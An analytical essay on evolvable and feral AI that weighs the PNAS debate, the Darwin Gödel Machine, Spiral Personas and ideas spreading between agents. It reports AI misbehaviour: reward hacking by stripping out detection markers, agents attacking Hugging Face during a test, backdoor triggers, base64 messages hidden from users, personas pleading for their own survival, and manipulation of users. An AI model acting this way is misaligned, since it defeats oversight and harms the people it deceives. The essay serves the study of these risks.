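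Even without evolving, a program can do things its author didn't want. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that checked each computer for an existing copy of itself. Because the check could be fooled, the worm was designed to install itself about one time in seven even when the check found a copy. Copies piled up and slowed thousands of machines until they were almost unusable, which Morris apparently had not intended.

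Boudry finds the history of computer viruses reassuring. Hackers and defenders have competed for decades without either side winning for good, and he expects the same if AI systems escape. That is plausible for software that people have to rewrite by hand, but less clear for a program that can determine why it was caught and change itself, because a defender who has studied one copy may not recognise the next.

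### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a paper on evolvable AI in the journal PNAS in 2026. They think AI is getting close to their "ecosystem" scenario, in which nobody controls reproduction. They cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, though they grant that this did not result from evolution. Boudry responded in essays, including *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), and then in a comment that PNAS published in July with a short reply. Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so they disagree mainly about how near the danger is.

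Their first objection to Boudry and Friederich is that many different people copy, modify and select AI models. Boudry thinks these people's varied aims make it *less* likely that AI systems will all become selfish. He compares them to independent dog breeders, who produced many different kinds of dogs.

The example of dogs only partly supports this. Breeds differ greatly in size and coat, but nearly all tolerate people, because few owners would keep a dog that didn't. When many people do the selecting, they produce variety only in the traits they disagree about. Suppose a modified model adds a line to its users' documents that recommends the model to others. Programmers and poets may want very different assistants, but the line would bring in new users from both groups, so it would spread among both unless people noticed and removed it.

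The second objection is that selection continues after a company releases a model, and may favour versions that hold attention or evade filters. Boudry replies that somebody is still breeding engagement bait, and the same reply applies to a spammer who keeps whichever program gets past the filter. But if the programs copy themselves without a spammer, the filter removes the ones it detects, as people weeding rice paddies removed the weeds they could spot, and the programs it misses become more common.

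Boudry accepts that this would make feral AI very hard to eradicate. Müller and colleagues go further and argue that any control less than 100% effective will select for ways around it. That seems too strong. Suppose each copy of a program makes 50 more before the next sweep and then stops running, and the sweep removes 99% of the new copies. On average, half a copy remains for each previous one, so the program dies out. A mutant that escapes the sweep 5% of the time would leave two and a half copies, and would spread. Imperfect sweeps can therefore work if they eliminate the program before such a mutant appears, much as vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone.

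How soon a dangerous mutant might appear depends on how many generations it takes. Boudry writes in one essay that a drive for self-preservation would take "thousands of generations of blind selection" to evolve, and in another that it would take millions of rounds. For a program that copies itself every hour, a thousand generations take six weeks and a million take 114 years. AI might also need fewer generations than animals did. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that an AI system could pass on improvements it had acquired and improve itself by design instead of relying on lucky mutations. But large models need expensive hardware, which makes them harder to copy unnoticed.

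Boudry also takes comfort that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A parasite that depends on one species does badly if that species disappears, and a feral program would similarly depend on computers that people keep running. But a fungus that infects many kinds of amphibian has probably wiped out dozens of species, because it can survive in one species after killing off another.

### What selectors can't see

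Boudry points out that dog breeders also judged only outward results. But the rare faults that worry Müller and colleagues matter more in software, because every copy of a model has the same fault, while a dog's rare fault is limited to that dog. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer who tests it in 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If people then have ten million conversations with the model, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times.

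The original paper also mentions hidden triggers that survive ordinary safety training, though Boudry complains that it gives no reference. This may refer to experiments like one from 2024, in which Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave only when a certain phrase or date appeared. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behavior. The experiment shows that selectors can miss a bad trait, but not that selection would produce one, because the researchers planted the triggers themselves.

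### Intelligence and control

Boudry answers the worry that selecting AI for intelligence will weaken human control with the example of chess programs, which people have made far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. He concludes that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He could also have mentioned border collies, which breeders selected partly for their ability to learn and which still obey people.

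But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so its skill can't help it get around a restriction. A system that writes code and operates computers has skills that could help it get around its developers' restrictions. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to find out how a test would score them. Their ability made them harder to contain, whether or not they had any desire to dominate. Greater intelligence can therefore weaken control even if Boudry is right about what AI wants.

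When an agent breaks out of a test but leaves no copies that vary and reproduce, the escape is an accident rather than the start of uncontrolled evolution, and developers can respond by changing the next model. Müller and colleagues describe a longer route to uncontrolled evolution, in which AI gains leverage over people through deception, and that leverage helps it gain the ability to reproduce with inherited variation. Each step is possible, but they don't estimate how likely any of them is.

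They argue that society should act on the worst outcomes experts consider possible, because waiting for certainty could be disastrous. Boudry objects that this kind of precaution ignores what people lose by not using a technology. His example is the AstraZeneca vaccine, which several countries suspended over fears of blood clots although Covid caused far more of them. The objection has force against slowing down AI in general, but little against banning the release of self-replicating agents. Boudry supports such a ban too, perhaps because few people would lose anything by it.

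### The Darwin Gödel Machine

According to the PNAS paper, the nearest thing to Tierra in current AI research is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that direct a language model. The system picks an agent, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Versions that work join the archive, and later versions may be based on them. Over many rounds, the best agent's success rate on a set of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%.

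Boudry points out that people chose the programming problems, and that success on them largely determines which agents reproduce. He concludes that people are still breeding these agents, and this seems right. An agent that gets better at coding also gets better at writing its successors, but which successors continue still depends on their test results.

The developers nevertheless got a result they didn't want. When they tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run their tests, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect those claims. This is reward hacking, which also happens under breeding. To be more like Tierra, the system would have to drop any test set by people and let agents multiply according to how well they obtained computing power.

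### Personas that users pass on

Some people think a kind of self-copying AI already exists, as characters that chatbots play and users help to spread. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) described hundreds of Reddit posts by people who believed they had "awakened" a conscious being in ChatGPT. These cases took off in April 2025, mostly with GPT-4o, which had become known for flattery. Lopez calls the characters "Spiral Personas" because they constantly talk about spirals. They also constantly talk about consciousness and their distress at losing their memory when a chat ends.

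Users typically introduced the persona on Reddit, then posted long texts it had written. Many also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, or "spores", longer descriptions that let a particular persona continue in a new chat or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half worked.

She had recorded 115 cases and guessed that there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands. She thinks most of the relationships harm the user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, and calls the harmful ones parasitic. When a reader asked for data, she said she hoped to do more proper research.

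Her method may make the personas look better at spreading than they are. She found them by reading public posts, so she would have missed any persona whose user kept quiet. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, her update from March 2026, reports that about 30% of cases led to a project, such as spreading seeds or founding an online community. Suppose that out of 1,000 people with such a persona, 900 never mention it, 70 only post about it, and 30 post about it and start a project. Someone reading Reddit would find that 30% had started a project, when the true figure was 3%.

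Many of the personas also don't seem to be copies of one another. Lopez found that GPT-4o produced the usual themes with little prompting, and most cases apparently began without a seed. Some users were upset to discover that other people's chatbots had the same "insights", and assumed somebody had stolen them. If one model independently produces the same character in a thousand chats, the characters resemble one another without being copies, like the laughs in Sperber's example.

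When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, the personas should have moved to other models if seeds and spores were enough to keep them going, or become rarer if GPT-4o was producing them. About half of the accounts that Lopez was following stopped posting about spirals. In the comments on *Persona Parasitology*, a Reddit moderator estimated from memory that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. These declines favour GPT-4o as the main source, but it returned for paying customers within days, and some users may just have lost interest.

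### Whether users' wishes explain the spread

A user who thinks her chatbot is a person who dies at the end of each chat has an obvious reason to save its description and ask others to help. One of Lopez's readers suggested that this was misguided altruism and had little in common with parasitism. Lopez replied that many users are also motivated by a sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. Both motives are human desires, and either could explain why users post.

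Flattery may be enough to explain the beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and who can still become convinced of something false, even if the chatbot tells only the truth. Suppose she has a hunch that a chatbot is conscious, and that five facts each double the odds of this while five others each halve them. Hearing all ten would leave the odds unchanged, but if she hears only the five that support her hunch and takes them for a fair sample, she multiplies the odds by 32. In the model, warning users about flattery reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

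This account involves no copying, but it doesn't fit every case equally well. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who brought the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances as evidence that it wasn't conscious. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger. A chatbot that merely agreed with its user would presumably have accepted the evidence. This one may have responded to signs that the user hoped to be contradicted, or it may have been continuing a story already under way.

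"Preference" is again ambiguous here, because users chose to post but some later regretted it. One apologized for all their posts and said the chatbot had been inducing psychosis. Like smokers, these users repeatedly did something they wouldn't have endorsed on reflection. Others remain happy with their personas, and Lopez thinks some of the relationships do no harm.

To show that the personas' own spread explains anything beyond what users prefer, someone would have to find features that help personas multiply without appealing to users. Messages that people can't read may be an example. Lopez found two chatbots exchanging messages in base64, a standard encoding that looks like gibberish, through users who pasted the text back and forth. One message contained a schedule for posting on social media. The users are unlikely to have wanted a schedule they couldn't read, but they also wouldn't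 have posted anything because of it. There is no sign that coded messages made personas more common.

*Persona Parasitology* uses the idea of parasitism to make predictions. It argues that the pattern of text is what gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A kind and sincere persona could therefore belong to a pattern that spreads by harming people. If selection is acting on these patterns, features that help them spread, such as pleas for continued existence and for AI rights, should persist across models, while decorative features such as spirals should drift or disappear. Distinct strains should also appear by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to public posting. If the personas still look much alike by then, that would count against strong selection.

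These are fair tests, although pleas for rights might persist simply because users find them moving. A reader of the essay raised the more basic objection that training produces the personas' behaviour, with hardly any cycle of reproduction. Selection could work through training only if people posted a persona's texts, and a later model learned the persona from them and led more people to post.

Part of that cycle does occur, because models learn about personas from what people write. "Sydney" was the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and became famous for declaring its love to a journalist. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) brought out the persona in later models by telling them "You are Sydney". This worked because the models had learned about Sydney from the many texts people wrote about it. Twelve models from five companies produced 378 texts each, so that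 researchers can compare personas. But models will also play Sherlock Holmes if asked, and learning about a character from text doesn't mean that the character makes people write more about it.

### Ideas that spread between AI agents

Researchers can test copying more directly by removing people from the process. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that AI agents pass to one another. They gave one agent a belief, such as a love of whales or the view that AI should dominate humans, and an urge to spread it, then watched whether other agents adopted it. To find versions that spread well, they had a language model write variations and kept the most successful, so people still directed the selection at this stage.

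In one experiment, one agent held a belief and could message five others working on a shared coding project. Benign ideas generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on some models, including Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

Another experiment tested longer chains. After two agents met briefly, the second lost its memory of the conversation, kept only its files, and went on to meet a new agent. If an agent passes an idea on in a fraction *p* of its meetings, the idea keeps spreading when agents have more than 1/*p* meetings each. With *p* at 0.2 and ten meetings each, every convert makes two more. If a warning reduces *p* to 0.02, every five converts make only one more, and the idea dies out. A brief warning in the agents' instructions did give them almost complete immunity.

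The content of the ideas often changed as they spread, without slowing them down. A message about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and kept mainly the request that each agent acknowledge the next. A message about America's technological dominance became one about the software the agents were running on. The part about passing the message on survived better than the ideology the researchers had planted, which alone would have been a poor guide to what the later messages said.

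This resembles the chain letters, in which the instruction to make copies stayed the same while names changed. But Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute much of the change to the agents' rewording, which moved the message towards content they accepted more readily and mixed it with their default instructions to be helpful. Sperber would call that attraction. To show selection as well, someone would have to compare versions within a chain and find that the ones that spread more replaced the others. Papadopoulos and colleagues regard such ideas as a real but currently limited risk.

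### Measuring how close a system is

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in a letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem until it can be measured. They propose checking AI systems for five properties. The table applies their list to three of the cases above.

| Property | Tierra's programs | Darwin Gödel Machine | Spiral Personas |
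|---|---|---|---|
| Makes new copies by itself | Yes | Yes, within the system | No, users help |
| Passes on its traits | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Has a source of variation | Copying errors | Rewriting by a language model | Rewriting by users and chatbots |
| Faces selection | Yes, for fast copying | Yes, on coding tests | Unclear |
| Can act on the outside world | No | Very little | Through users |

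The list is useful because no single property makes a system dangerous. Tierra has the first four properties and can't harm anyone. An ordinary computer virus can do a lot of damage with almost no variation. But the list combines selection by benchmarks and selection by survival into one property, and Boudry's argument depends on the difference between them.

Rana and Singh also want firm limits on release. They say developers should forbid AI systems to obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and should test in advance that they can shut a system down. These rules are sensible, but they don't set a limit on evolvability. One possible measure is the average number of new copies each copy makes without anyone's approval. If that number stays above one, the population grows until something stops it.

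That number wouldn't show whether the copies were evolving. Rana and Singh also propose that developers keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and modified models, which investigators could use to check. If the records also noted why each version was kept, they would show which traits people had chosen and which had spread without anyone choosing them.
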